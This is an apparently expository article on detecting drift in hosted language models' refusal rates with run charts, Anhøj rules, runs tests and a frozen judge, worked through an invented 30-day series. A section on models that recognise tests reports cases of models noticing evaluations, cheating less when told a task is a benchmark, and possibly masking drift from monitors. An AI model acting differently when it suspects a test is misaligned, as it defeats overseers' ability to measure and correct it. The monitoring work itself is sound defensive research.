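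Most of this noise came from randomness in the models' answers, which accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in comparisons between versions. The judge accounted for 2% to 16%, and the rest came from real differences between versions that varied from question to question. When the judge scored the same 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Even where the judge's share was 16%, a perfectly consistent judge would have reduced the standard error by only 8%, whereas doubling the number of questions would have reduced it by 29%.

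The next step was to work out the smallest detectable drift. Kaplan defines it as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. These are the values, in percentage points, for four comparisons that found little or no drift:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful or correct examples in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
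| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% or 0% harmful training | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct-advice training or none | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: correct-advice training or none | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The best figure for self-interest is about 3 points because Qwen with reasoning on gives the desired answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little. That precision is partly a misleading effect of scores near the ceiling, since a 30-point change did not show up in the same setting. The figures for harmful requests are much worse, at 11 to 23 points, because that set has only 35 requests, each in a single wording, while the other two sets have 30 questions in six wordings.

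Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. By that rule, detecting a 4-point fall in refusals would take between about 270 and 1,190 harmful requests, instead of 35. A monitor with a fixed set of questions may need fewer, because Kaplan's margin of error also covers the choice of questions. That margin is meant for conclusions about the model's general willingness to refuse, but the monitor may only need to detect whether answers to its own questions have changed.

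The distinction also affects how to count paraphrases. If the model is unchanged, its answers to six wordings of one request vary almost independently. But a new filter that recognises the underlying request could block all six at once. Kaplan found that treating paraphrases as separate evidence would understate the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three. A set of 200 different requests is therefore better than 33 requests in six wordings each.

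Hosted models add noise that is hard to control. Readings of the same unmodified Qwen on different server instances differed by up to about 3 points. In one comparison, the later server scored 2.8 points lower, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3. When Kaplan set aside replies that had misunderstood the question, the gap shrank to 0.3 points, so much of it may have come from how the judge labelled confused answers. Customers of a hosted model can't put both versions on the same machine, as they could if they rented a server.

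The null test still works on a hosted endpoint with a small adjustment. For a week or two before the series begins, the monitor sends the whole set twice a day, alternating between the two copies so that both cover the same hours. Differences between the copies show how random the answers are. If the rates differ more from day to day than between copies on the same day, something else is varying, perhaps the server or the routing, and limits based only on the answers' randomness will be too narrow. The models in Kaplan's study have 8 and 9 billion parameters and ran on rented hardware, so its exact figures may not apply to a large commercial model.

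### Keeping the judge constant

A judge that changes during the series can create a shift that looks just like a change in the model. Suppose the judge correctly labels a share *a* of real refusals, and mislabels a share *b* of compliant answers as refusals. Then

measured rate = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × true rate.

If the judge labels 98% of refusals (*a*) and 5% of non-refusals (*b*) as refusals, a true refusal rate of 90% gives a measured rate of 88.7%. If an update to the judge lowers *a* to 94%, the measured rate becomes 85.1%. The chart then shows a fall of 3.6 points although the model has not changed.

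If the judge is a hosted model, its provider can update it silently too. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in their proposal for monitoring AI in hospitals, *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, that judge models need validation and continuing oversight of their own. The simplest protection is to use an open-weight judge, keep a copy of its weights, and fix its prompt and temperature. Human judges can't be kept constant like this. Ford and colleagues had different numbers of raters in their two rounds. Their main statistical model allows for some raters being harsher than others, but the simple shares of harmful answers do not.

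To check the judge's consistency, the monitor can have it rescore the same few hundred stored answers every week. The answers don't change, so any lasting change in their labels must come from the judge. If a better judge becomes available, the monitor should rescore the whole archive with it and redraw the chart, so that the chart never combines scores from different judges. Kaplan rescored stored replies with a second judge, which graded them from 1 to 7 and agreed with the first on the main results.

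A constant judge doesn't have to be perfect. Kaplan argues that its blind spots and biases cancel when it scores the model before and after a change. This is right about false alarms, but the formula shows that the judge's errors also shrink real changes. With *a* at 98% and *b* at 5%, a true fall of 4 points appears as 3.7. More seriously, *a* and *b* may depend on the style of the answers. If a new version of the model declines politely and then offers related general information, a judge that correctly classified "I can't help with that" may start counting refusals as compliance, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

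Simple labels reduce this risk. Kaplan's judge agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 answers when it only had to decide whether the model had refused or complied. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families to score their answers. The judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts but differed substantially on which answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. A refusal rate is therefore steadier to chart than a rate of harmful answers, even though the rate of harmful answers is closer to what most people care about.

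### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a probe as a test may answer it differently from a real request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

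Other recent models can tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within a few months.

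Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more limited and mixed.

In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark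 reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers cheating on one task, not refusals.

Kaplan's smaller models showed no such effect. Two AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, with harmful requests rated the most test-like. But among the 30 questions on self-interest, answers to the more test-like ones drifted no less than answers to the others. Kaplan notes that this offers little reassurance if a model hides its drift on purpose.

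A constant rate of test recognition is tolerable, because the series will still show changes in how the model behaves when it suspects a test. But an update that also changes the recognition rate can hide a change in behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 80% when it doesn't, and it suspects two-thirds of the probes. The measured refusal rate is 90%. An update then lowers the refusal rate for unsuspected requests to 70% but makes the model suspect 80% of the probes. The measured rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, which is still 90%, so the chart stays flat even though the refusal rate in real use has fallen by 10 points.

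No analysis of the chart can recover that loss, so the only remedy is to make the probes look less like tests. Benchmark questions tend to be tidy, complete and free of context, while real users make typos, include irrelevant details and ask follow-up questions. Kaplan recommends probes drawn unpredictably from real use. Mixing the harmful probes with their harmless partners also helps a little, because an account that sends only harmful requests, 200 a day, is unlike any ordinary customer, and a provider might restrict it or treat its requests differently.

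### The running example

In the invented series, the monitor sends each of 200 different harmful requests once a day for 30 days, in new conversations and with fixed settings. A frozen judge labels each answer as a refusal or compliance, which gives 6,000 scored answers. The monitor sends the harmless partners on the same schedule, but they don't count towards the 200, and their results form a separate series.

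To keep the arithmetic simple, every probe has the same chance of a refusal, 90% up to day 15 and 86% from day 16, and all answers are independent of each other. The binomial formula is then exact. The standard error of a day's refusal rate at 90% is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.0212, or about 2.1 percentage points.

The standard error for a single day is slightly larger at 86% than at 90%, about 2.5 points. The fall of 4 points is about 1.9 times the standard error of a single day before the change. On about 4% of days before the change, the rate will be 86% or lower by chance, and on about 6% of days after it, the rate will still reach 90%. By Kaplan's definition, comparing two single days could reliably detect only a fall of 8 or 9 points, about twice the size of this one.

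In a real set of probes, refusal rates would vary more from request to request, which would make a shift easier to detect. If the model always refused 160 of the 200 requests and refused the other 40 half the time, the average would still be 90%, but the standard error would drop to 1.6 points. If it then refused those 40 borderline requests only 30% of the time, the average would fall to 86%, a shift of 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.9.

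## Drawing and reading the chart

A run chart of refusals has one point per period, straight lines joining the points, and a horizontal centre line at the median. With 200 probes a day, a day is the natural period. Pooling the answers by week would reduce the typical error from 2.1 percentage points to 0.8, but the chart would gain only about four points a month, and the published limits for run charts start at ten points. Daily points also show changes that last a single day.

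### Building the chart

*Run Charts Revisited* (Anhøj and Olesen, 2014), a study of run charts for hospitals, recommends drawing the median once there are at least 12 points, and preferably 20 or more. If at least 20 points show only random variation, the analyst freezes the median so later points can't move it. The median suits refusal rates better than the mean because equal numbers of baseline points fall on each side of it even when the distribution is lopsided, as it usually is near 100%.

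Vertical marks show known events, such as a release the provider announced or a change the monitor made to the judge. The monitor should take their dates from a log kept as events happen, because someone who looks for an explanation only after seeing a dip can nearly always find a nearby event that seems to explain it.

Days without data should appear as gaps. Some software fills them by interpolation, which can artificially lengthen runs. If the days on either side of a four-day gap are both below the centre line, the four interpolated points will be too, and a run of two becomes a run of six.

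### The two Anhøj rules

Jacob Anhøj, of the Copenhagen hospital Rigshospitalet, developed two rules for deciding whether a run chart shows a shift. Both depend on *n*, the number of points that don't fall exactly on the centre line. A point on the line neither adds to a run nor breaks it. The chart signals a shift if either of these is true:

- The longest run has more than log₂(*n*) + 3 points, rounded to the nearest whole number.
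- The graph crosses the centre line fewer times than the 5th percentile of a binomial distribution with *n* − 1 trials and probability ½.

The first rule uses a logarithm because each extra point halves the chance of a run lasting that long, while doubling the length of the series doubles the number of places where a long run could start. In random order the longest run is therefore about log₂(*n*) points, and it is within three points of that about 95% of the time. The second rule treats each step between neighbouring points as equally likely to cross the line or not. The number of crossings is one less than the number of runs, so this is a runs test that checks only for too few runs.

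For 24 points, log₂(24) + 3 is 7.58, which rounds to 8, so a run of nine or more points is a signal. There are 23 steps between the points. Seven or fewer crossings would occur by chance 4.7% of the time and eight or fewer 10.5% of the time, so the lower limit is 8, and seven or fewer crossings are a signal.

The first 26 days of the invented series might look like this:

| Days | Refusals out of 200 |
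|---|---|
| 1–14 | 183, 181, 176, 178, 185, 180, 182, 174, 179, 177, 187, 180, 175, 184 |
| 15 | 181 |
| 16–26 | 173, 168, 176, 171, 165, 174, 179, 170, 175, 172, 167 |

After two weeks, the monitor freezes the median at 180. Days 6 and 12 fall exactly on it, which leaves 24 points to count. Every day from day 16 is below the line, so the longest run has 11 points. The graph crosses the line only seven times, so both the longest-run rule and the crossings rule signal a change.

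### Frozen and recomputed medians

If the monitor had instead recomputed the median from all 26 days, it would have been 176.5. Five of the first 15 days, along with day 22 and its 179 refusals, would move from on or below the old line to above the new one. The longest run would have six points, and the graph would cross the line nine times. The limits for 26 points are again 8 and 8, so neither rule would signal, even though the data are the same.

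A recomputed median moves towards the change because half of all the points must lie on each side of it. Other series would show a smaller contrast than this one. Anhøj and Olesen's simulations compared the two kinds of median only in series where nothing had changed, so they do not measure the average loss. In those series, the frozen median gave slightly more false signals from the long-run rule, and the difference faded in longer charts.

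Those simulations put the frozen line at the true level, but a real monitor has to estimate that level. The median of 14 days typically misses it by about 1.4 refusals, so an unchanged model will spend more of its days on one side of the line. *Joint distribution for number of crossings and longest run* (Wentzel-Larsen and Anhøj, 2019) tabulates the exact probability of every combination of crossings and longest run for 16 points. In those tables, the two rules together give a false signal 4.7% of the time if half the days fall on each side of the line, but 8.3% if 60% fall on one side. An error of only 1.1 refusals in the line is enough to cause a 60–40 split. If the delay is acceptable, a monitor should therefore collect 20 or 30 baseline days before freezing the median.

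A frozen line eventually goes out of date. *Introducing qicharts2*, a chapter of an online textbook on control charts, allows a new line only if the shift is sustained, has a known cause, goes in the desired direction and is likely to continue. It strongly advises against software that redraws the line automatically after every shift. The condition about direction is especially useful for safety measurements. If a monitor drew a new line after each unexplained fall, the refusal rate could drop from 90% to 70% in five steps, and each new stretch of the chart would look normal.

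### What different changes look like

After a shift in location, the points scatter around a new level, as they do from day 16. A drift is harder to see at first. In a ten-day rollout of the same change, the expected rate each day falls by only about a fifth of the ordinary daily error. The early points therefore look like noise, and the drift becomes visible only as the points move further from the frozen line.

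An outlier is a single point far from the rest, such as 150 refusals on one day. The Anhøj rules treat it like any other point below the line, so the analyst has to find it by eye or with control limits. The stored answers from that day will often show whether the cause was the model or a server error.

Neither rule responds to a change of scale, because both ignore how far points are from the line. Two versions served on alternate days would make the graph cross the line unusually often, but the second rule tests only for too few crossings. *A run chart is not a run chart* (Anhøj, 2019) explains that too many crossings in hospital data usually point to a badly designed measure or a sampling problem. Hosted models could alternate for other reasons, such as a provider rotating traffic between servers. To detect this, a monitor can add an upper limit on crossings. For 24 points, 16 or more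 crossings would be a signal, and this test alone would give a false signal 4.7% of the time.

When a refusal rate changes, its scatter changes too. With 200 answers a day, the binomial formula gives a typical daily error of 1.0 percentage point at a refusal rate of 98%, 2.1 at 90%, 3.2 at 70% and 3.5 at 50%. If a model drops from 90% to 70%, the points on its chart will therefore scatter about 50% more widely, even if its new behaviour is steady. Wider scatter counts as separate evidence only if it exceeds what the new level would produce.

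### A second chart for changes that cancel out

A total can stay flat when an update makes a model refuse some probes more and others less. *Introducing qicharts2* shows the same effect in hospital data, where a chart of urinary tract infections in six hospitals combined has no signal, but separate charts show shifts in two of the hospitals. But small shifts in the same direction add up, and may be detectable only in the total.

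Updates to language models often have mixed effects. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) measured how accurately successive OpenAI models classified text with several prompts. In 55% of the updates, accuracy rose with some prompts and fell with others on the same task. The study covers accuracy, so it doesn't show how often updates have mixed effects on refusals.

Charts for separate topics will reveal such a change if it differs by topic. If it doesn't, the monitor needs to measure the spread across individual probes, and one answer per probe per day isn't enough for that. Each answer is either a refusal or not, so the average of a day's 200 outcomes determines their spread. The monitor can instead send every probe twice a day, as in the null test, and plot the share of probes whose two answers disagree.

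A probe that the model refuses with probability *p* gets two different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all the probes, the expected disagreement is

2 × [average rate × (1 − average rate) − *V*],

where *V* is the variance of the refusal rates from probe to probe. If the average stays the same, disagreement falls when the rates move apart and rises when they move together.

Suppose the model refuses each of the 200 probes 90% of the time. About 36 probes a day will get two different answers, with a standard error of 5.4. After an update, the model always refuses 160 of the probes and refuses the other 40 half the time. The average is still 90%, so the main chart stays level, but disagreement drops to 20 probes a day, a fall of about three standard errors. Milder changes are much harder to detect. If half the probes rise to 95% and half fall to 85%, disagreement moves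 only from 36 to 35. If two groups of probes exchange refusal rates, it doesn't change.

To find these cases, the monitor must compare each probe with its own history. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a question that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. The equivalent here is a probe that the model used to refuse and now answers. The study could count flips from one answer per version because it always took the model's most probable next word, which made the answers reproducible.

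A single flip between labels means little under ordinary random sampling. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the five seeds. At a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes the flips at zero to small numerical differences in the hardware and to the judge, which alone accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 flips. A monitor should therefore compare refusal counts over a week or two, so that a probe that falls from 13 refusals out of 14 to 5 out of 14 stands out from probes that flipped once.

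### How well the rules perform

Anhøj and Olesen simulated 1,000 charts of every length from 2 to 100 points, using normally distributed data. Without a shift, each rule gave false signals about 5% of the time at any length. In 20-point charts with a shift of one standard deviation, the long-run rule signalled about 70% of the time and the crossings rule about 60%. When the shift exceeded 1.5 standard deviations, more than 90% of 20-point charts signalled. In the charts with a shift, every point came after the change and the centre line stayed at the old level. The 20-point figures therefore apply to a monitor with 20 days of data from the changed model, whereas the 26-day example above has 11.

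In *Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis*, Anhøj (2015) simulated 18,000 run charts with different numbers of points before and after a possible shift of two standard deviations. He compared his rules with two sets named after other health-care researchers, Carey and Perla. The table gives the results for 12 points before the shift and 12 after, which is close to the invented series, where the shift is 1.9 standard deviations.

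| Rule set | Shortest run that signals | Shortest trend that signals | False signals | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhøj | 9 points | No trend rule | 7.3% | 88.5% |
| Carey | 8 points | 6 points | 9.9% | 88.4% |
| Perla | 6 points | 5 points | 46.6% | 99.0% |

The Perla rules miss almost no changes, but they also signal in nearly half of the series where nothing changed. If a model changes this much in one month out of ten, a signal from the Anhøj rules has a 57% chance of being real, compared with 19% for the Perla rules. The Carey rules are almost as good as Anhøj's.

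Much of the difference comes from the trend rule, which signals when several points in a row all rise or all fall. In the 2019 article, Anhøj puts the false signal rate of the five-point version at around 20%. The rule is also very poor at finding trends. Anhøj and Olesen added a drift of 0.3 standard deviations per point, which moved the level by about 30 standard deviations over 100 points, yet the rule signalled on only about 20% of the charts. The long-run and crossings rules detected the same drift almost every time within 20 points. Anhøj and Olesen call the trend rule "virtually useless" and recommend dropping it.

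The difference between two neighbouring points has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of a single point, so a drift of 0.3 standard deviations per point makes the next point higher only 58% of the time. An unusually high point also tends to be followed by a lower one, which ends a run of rises. But as the drift continues, the average distance from a frozen median keeps growing.

*Smooth operator* (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2020) revised the limits using exact probabilities instead of simulations. The original rules' false signal rate changes abruptly as points are added, for example from 10.3% at 45 points to 6.4% at 46, because both limits are whole numbers. The revision, called "best box", chooses the pair of limits for each chart length that best detects a shift of 0.8 standard deviations while keeping the false signal rate at or below 7.5%. A 24-point chart now signals if it has a run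 of eight or more, or fewer than six crossings. A refinement, "cut box", also signals if the chart has exactly six crossings and a longest run of exactly seven.

| Version, 24 points | False signals | Shifts of 0.8 standard deviations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.6% | 56.5% |
| Best box | 7.1% | 59.0% |
| Cut box | 7.3% | 60.8% |

These gains are too small to matter much in monitoring, where it would be better to use the original rules and collect more baseline days. All of this evidence comes from the inventor of the rules or his co-authors. They published their code, and the exact calculations agree with the simulated false signal rates. But every result assumes independent points, and the simulated shifts were mostly sudden. The rates also assume that someone reads the chart once, at a length chosen in advance. Checking it every day produces more false alarms.

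### Adding control limits

*Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, from the same textbook as *Introducing qicharts2*, gives two reasons to add control limits to a run chart. The limits quickly reveal large changes, including brief ones that run rules miss, and they show the range in which a stable process normally stays.

For a refusal rate of 90% and 200 answers, the binomial formula puts the limits at 83.6% and 96.4%, so a day with 167 refusals or fewer is a signal. In the example above, day 20 has 165 refusals and signals immediately, while the long-run rule, applied daily, would first signal on day 23. If the rate falls four points, to 86%, about 18% of days will cross the lower limit, and the average wait for a signal will be five or six days. If it falls only to 88%, about 4% of days will cross the limit, and the average wait will be about four weeks. Run rules are more useful for such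 small, lasting changes.

*Sense and sensibility* (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018) compared the Anhøj rules with a fuller set of limit-based rules, the Western Electric rules of 1956. These also signal when, for example, two out of three successive points lie more than two standard deviations from the centre on the same side. In 60,000 simulated series with either no shift or a shift of two standard deviations, both sets of rules performed well with 10 points. With 20 or 40 points the Anhøj rules did slightly better, partly because the chance that some point falls outside a fixed limit grows with every point added. For three-sigma limits alone, that chance reaches about 10% at 40 points.

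The main argument against control limits is that they need a model of the noise. *Quality Improvement Charts* (Anhøj, 2025) lists eleven types of control chart, each with its own assumed distribution. Binomial limits are too wide for a fixed set of very different probes, but they can also be much too narrow. Anhøj plots the weekly share of emergency patients whom British hospitals saw within four hours. With more than 250,000 patients a week, the binomial limits are narrower than the ordinary variation between weeks. The same problem would arise for a hosted model whose refusal rate varies a little from server to server, if the monitor sent enough probes.

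The usual remedy is to estimate the noise from the data. One type of chart sets its limits at the mean plus or minus 2.66 times the average difference between neighbouring points. In the 14 baseline days above, that average is 5.3 refusals, so the limits are about 166 and 194. Day 20 is still outside them, but only just, and the limits are rough because they are based on only 13 differences.

Anhøj recommends checking the runs first and calculating limits only if the runs look random. If the monitor in the example skipped this check and calculated binomial limits from all 26 days, the mean would be 176.6 refusals and the lower limit 163. No day falls below 163, so the chart would look stable even though the refusal rate had dropped on day 16.

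## Computing the runs test and finding how large a change it can detect

The runs test gives the probability that a random ordering would produce as few runs as the series contains, whereas the run-chart rules give only a yes or no. The test's formula also shows in advance how large a change it can detect. Its ability to detect a small change in a refusal rate depends heavily on whether the monitor counts runs of single answers or runs of daily rates.

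### The formula

Let *n*₁ points lie above the centre line and *n*₂ below it, with *n* = *n*₁ + *n*₂. In random order, two neighbouring points lie on opposite sides with probability 2*n*₁*n*₂ / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. A series has *n* − 1 pairs of neighbours, so the expected number of crossings is 2*n*₁*n*₂ / *n*. The number of runs is one more than the number of crossings, which gives

mean = 2*n*₁*n*₂ / *n* + 1

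variance = 2*n*₁*n*₂(2*n*₁*n*₂ − *n*) / [*n*²(*n* − 1)].

The test statistic *z* is the observed number of runs minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). In a long random series, *z* roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so it falls below −1.64 about 5% of the time.

Suppose a month of daily rates has 15 days above the median and 15 below. The mean is 2 × 225 / 30 + 1 = 16 runs. The variance is 450 × 420 / (900 × 29) = 7.24, so the standard deviation is 2.69. If the chart has only 8 runs, *z* = (8 − 16) / 2.69, or about −3.0. Under the normal distribution, a value that low occurs 0.15% of the time.

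Run counts are whole numbers and the normal distribution is continuous, so DescTools by default moves the observed count half a run towards the mean. This gives *z* = −2.8 and a probability of 0.27%. The exact probability is 0.23%.

Bradley (1960), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Tests*, a survey for the US Air Force, derives the exact probabilities by counting orders. Put the *n*₁ upper marks in a row, which leaves *n*₁ − 1 gaps between them. To split the row into *k* runs, choose *k* − 1 of the gaps and widen them. Do the same for the lower marks, then interleave the two sets of runs, starting with either kind. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the probability of exactly 2*k* runs is

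2 × C(*n*₁ − 1, *k* − 1) × C(*n*₂ − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *n*₁).

When the number of runs is odd, one kind of mark has one more run than the other, and the formula adds the two cases for which kind that is. With 15 marks of each kind there are about 155 million possible orders, and 350,772 of them have eight runs or fewer.

According to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Runs Test*, the normal approximation is quite good with at least 10 points on each side of the line. DescTools calculates exact probabilities by default for up to 30 points. A monthly chart of daily rates meets both conditions, but there is little reason to use the approximation because a computer does the exact calculation in no noticeable time.

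Because the number of runs is a whole number, an exact test can have only certain false-alarm rates. In Penn State's *Test for Randomness*, a supervisor at a paint factory weighs 16 cans and wants a test at about the 1% level. Signalling at four runs or fewer, or 14 or more, gives false alarms 1.8% of the time. Changing the limits to three and 15 lowers that to 0.25%. Changing only the upper limit to 15 gives 1.0%, but the test then needs stronger evidence to signal too many runs than too few. The cans form seven runs, which is no evidence against random order.

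### Ties and the choice of line

Software packages and textbooks treat points on the line differently. Run charts leave them out, Minitab and DescTools count them as below, and Penn State's course puts them in the upper half. The choice can decide the result. In the 26 invented days charted earlier, with the median frozen at 180 refusals, two days fall exactly on the line:

| Treatment of the two ties | Above | Below | Runs | *z* |
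|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 7 | 17 | 8 | −1.5 |
| Count as below | 7 | 19 | 10 | −0.6 |
| Count as above | 9 | 17 | 8 | −2.1 |

Only the last version passes the 5% threshold, so the monitor should choose a rule for ties before the series begins. Leaving ties out is reasonable, because a day whose value falls on the line does not show which side the level is on.

The 26 days also show why it matters where the line comes from. With the ties left out, the exact probability of eight runs or fewer is 11%, so the runs test does not signal. The crossings rule did signal on the same sequence, because under that rule the probability of seven crossings or fewer is 4.7%. The runs formula treats the split of 7 days above the line and 17 below as fixed. But when the line comes from earlier data, a lopsided split is itself evidence that the level has moved, and the binomial distribution behind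 the crossings rule takes that into account.

Wentzel-Larsen and Anhøj note that the binomial distribution is wrong when the median comes from the series under test, because half the points must lie on each side and the marks are therefore not fully independent. A monitor with a frozen line should use the binomial limit, and one that takes the median from the whole series should use the runs formula. If the monitor recomputes the median from all 26 days, the series has 13 days on each side and 10 runs. The exact probability of 10 or fewer runs by chance is then 8%.

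### Testing one side

A lasting shift or drift in the level produces too few runs, so monitoring for one should test only for too few. With 15 points on each side, random order gives 11 runs or fewer 4.6% of the time, so 11 is the limit for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test splits the 5% between both ends, so it signals only at 10 runs or fewer, or 22 or more. In the running example, a fall from 90% to 86%, the one-sided test detects the change about 64% of the time and the two-sided test about 58%.

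The test is one-sided in the number of runs, not in the direction of the change, so it covers rises in refusals as well as falls. Anyone who also wants to detect alternation between two versions should use the two-sided test. They have to decide before looking at the data, since picking the side afterwards doubles the false alarm rate.

### Why small shifts are hard to find

Suppose the monitor skips the daily totals and counts runs in the raw sequence of *n* answers, each a refusal or a compliance. Halfway through, the refusal rate falls by *d*, from *p* + *d*/2 to *p* − *d*/2.

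Two neighbouring answers with the same refusal rate *q* differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Averaging this over the two halves gives

2*p*(1 − *p*) − *d*²/2.

The terms in *d* cancel, because one half lies as far above the average rate as the other lies below it. Only the squared term remains, and the square of a small number is very small. Over *n* answers, the change removes about *nd*²/2 runs. In a long series the standard deviation of the number of runs is about 2√*n* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing one by the other gives the expected size of *z*:

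runs *z* = √*n* × *d*² / [4*p*(1 − *p*)].

Now suppose that the monitor knows when the change came and compares the refusal rates of the two halves. The difference is *d*, and its standard error is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so

direct *z* = √*n* × *d* / [2√(*p*(1 − *p*))].

This is proportional to *d* itself. Squaring it and dividing by √*n* gives the runs *z*:

runs *z* = (direct *z*)² / √*n*.

With 6,000 answers, √*n* is about 77. For the runs *z* to reach 1.64, the direct *z* would have to be above 11, and a change that large would be obvious without a test.

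To detect a fall from 90% to 86% with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the direct comparison needs about 1,630 answers, or eight days of the running example. The runs test on single answers needs about 430,000, or almost six years. For a fall half as large, the direct comparison needs roughly four times as many answers and the runs test roughly sixteen times as many.

Related tests have the same weakness. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, consider a trial in which every patient tries two treatments. They sort the differences between the treatments by absolute size and examine the resulting sequence of pluses and minuses. When one treatment is better for enough of the patients, counting the pluses is among the best possible tests in large samples. Counting runs of pluses and minuses was "grossly suboptimal" in every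 case they studied.

The runs test is better suited to detecting sequences in which each outcome depends on the one before. *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* cites a 1947 result that the test is reasonably powerful at detecting this kind of dependence. A shift in level also makes neighbouring answers agree more often, but only slightly. In the running example, it creates a correlation of 0.004 between one answer and the next.

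### Three analyses of the running example

The table shows three analyses of the same 6,000 answers. The last column gives the probability of a signal in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Analysis | Expected size of *z* | Probability of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of single answers | 0.3 | 9% |
| Runs of daily rates, split at their median | 2.1 | 64% |
| Before-and-after comparison, date known | 4.8 | over 99% |

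Counting runs of single answers is nearly useless here. With an average refusal rate of 88%, random order would give about 1,268 runs, with a standard deviation of 16. The change removes only five runs, so the test signals a change barely more often than it would if nothing had changed.

Grouping the answers by day makes the test far stronger, because averaging 200 answers removes most of the noise and leaves the shift intact. The fall of 4 points is about an eighth of the standard deviation of a single answer, but almost two standard errors of a daily rate. About 81% of the days before the change lie above the median of the whole series, compared with 19% of the days after it. The formula for the runs *z* applies to these marks as well, with *n* = 30, *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.62:

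√30 × 0.62² / (4 × 0.25) = 2.1.

Going from 6,000 points to 30 divides √*n* by about 14, but the shift in the share of marks is so much larger that the other part of the formula grows about a hundredfold.

Larger groups help only up to a point, because a series with very few points can't have a surprisingly low number of runs. In this example, the expected *z* is 1.7 for half-day groups, 2.1 for three-day groups, and 1.7 for five-day groups. Daily groups are therefore about as good as any, and they show the date of a change more precisely than three-day groups.

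The before-and-after comparison does better because it uses the size of each day's count as well as the date of the change. To separate these two advantages, the monitor could keep the above-or-below marks but compare the share of days above the line before and after day 16. With shares of 81% and 19%, the expected *z* is 3.4. Reducing each day to a mark lowers the expected *z* by about 1.4, and counting runs without using the date lowers it by another 1.3.

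The runs test can do worse on a single series than it does on average. In the 26 days charted earlier, runs around the recomputed median give a *z* of −1.6, just short of a signal. The model refused 90.1% of the probes in the first 15 days and 85.9% in the other 11, and comparing these rates directly gives a *z* of 4.6.

The date has to come from outside the series, for example from a provider's changelog. Picking the day on which the chart seems to drop and then comparing the rates before and after it will produce "significant" differences in many series where nothing changed.

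When the date of a change is unknown, a monitor can still compare the rates before and after each possible date, provided it uses a higher threshold. A 30-day series can be divided in 29 places. If the monitor tries them all, dividing the 5% false alarm rate by 29 gives a safe threshold of 2.9 for *z*. The change in the running example would exceed this threshold at least 96% of the time. Not knowing the date therefore reduces the chance of detection much less than relying on the runs test does.

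Chauvin and colleagues took a similar approach to finding changes at unknown times. They compared two neighbouring windows of 24 hourly samples and moved the pair along the series. They reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. Even with this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes, at 29 of the 189 endpoints.

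### Changes the test misses

A change before the first day of the series leaves no trace in the order of the points. Suppose a provider updates a model on Monday, its refusal rate falls from 98% to 90%, and the monitor starts on Tuesday. Every day then has the same expected rate, and the runs test signals no more often than chance. The formula covers this case if one allows for changes at other times. When a share *f* of the answers comes after the change, the expected size of *z* is

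√*n* × *f*(1 − *f*) × *d*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the average rate over the series. The factor *f*(1 − *f*) is largest when the change comes halfway and zero when it comes before the start. The only remedy for an early change is an outside reference, such as an earlier measurement with the same probes and judge.

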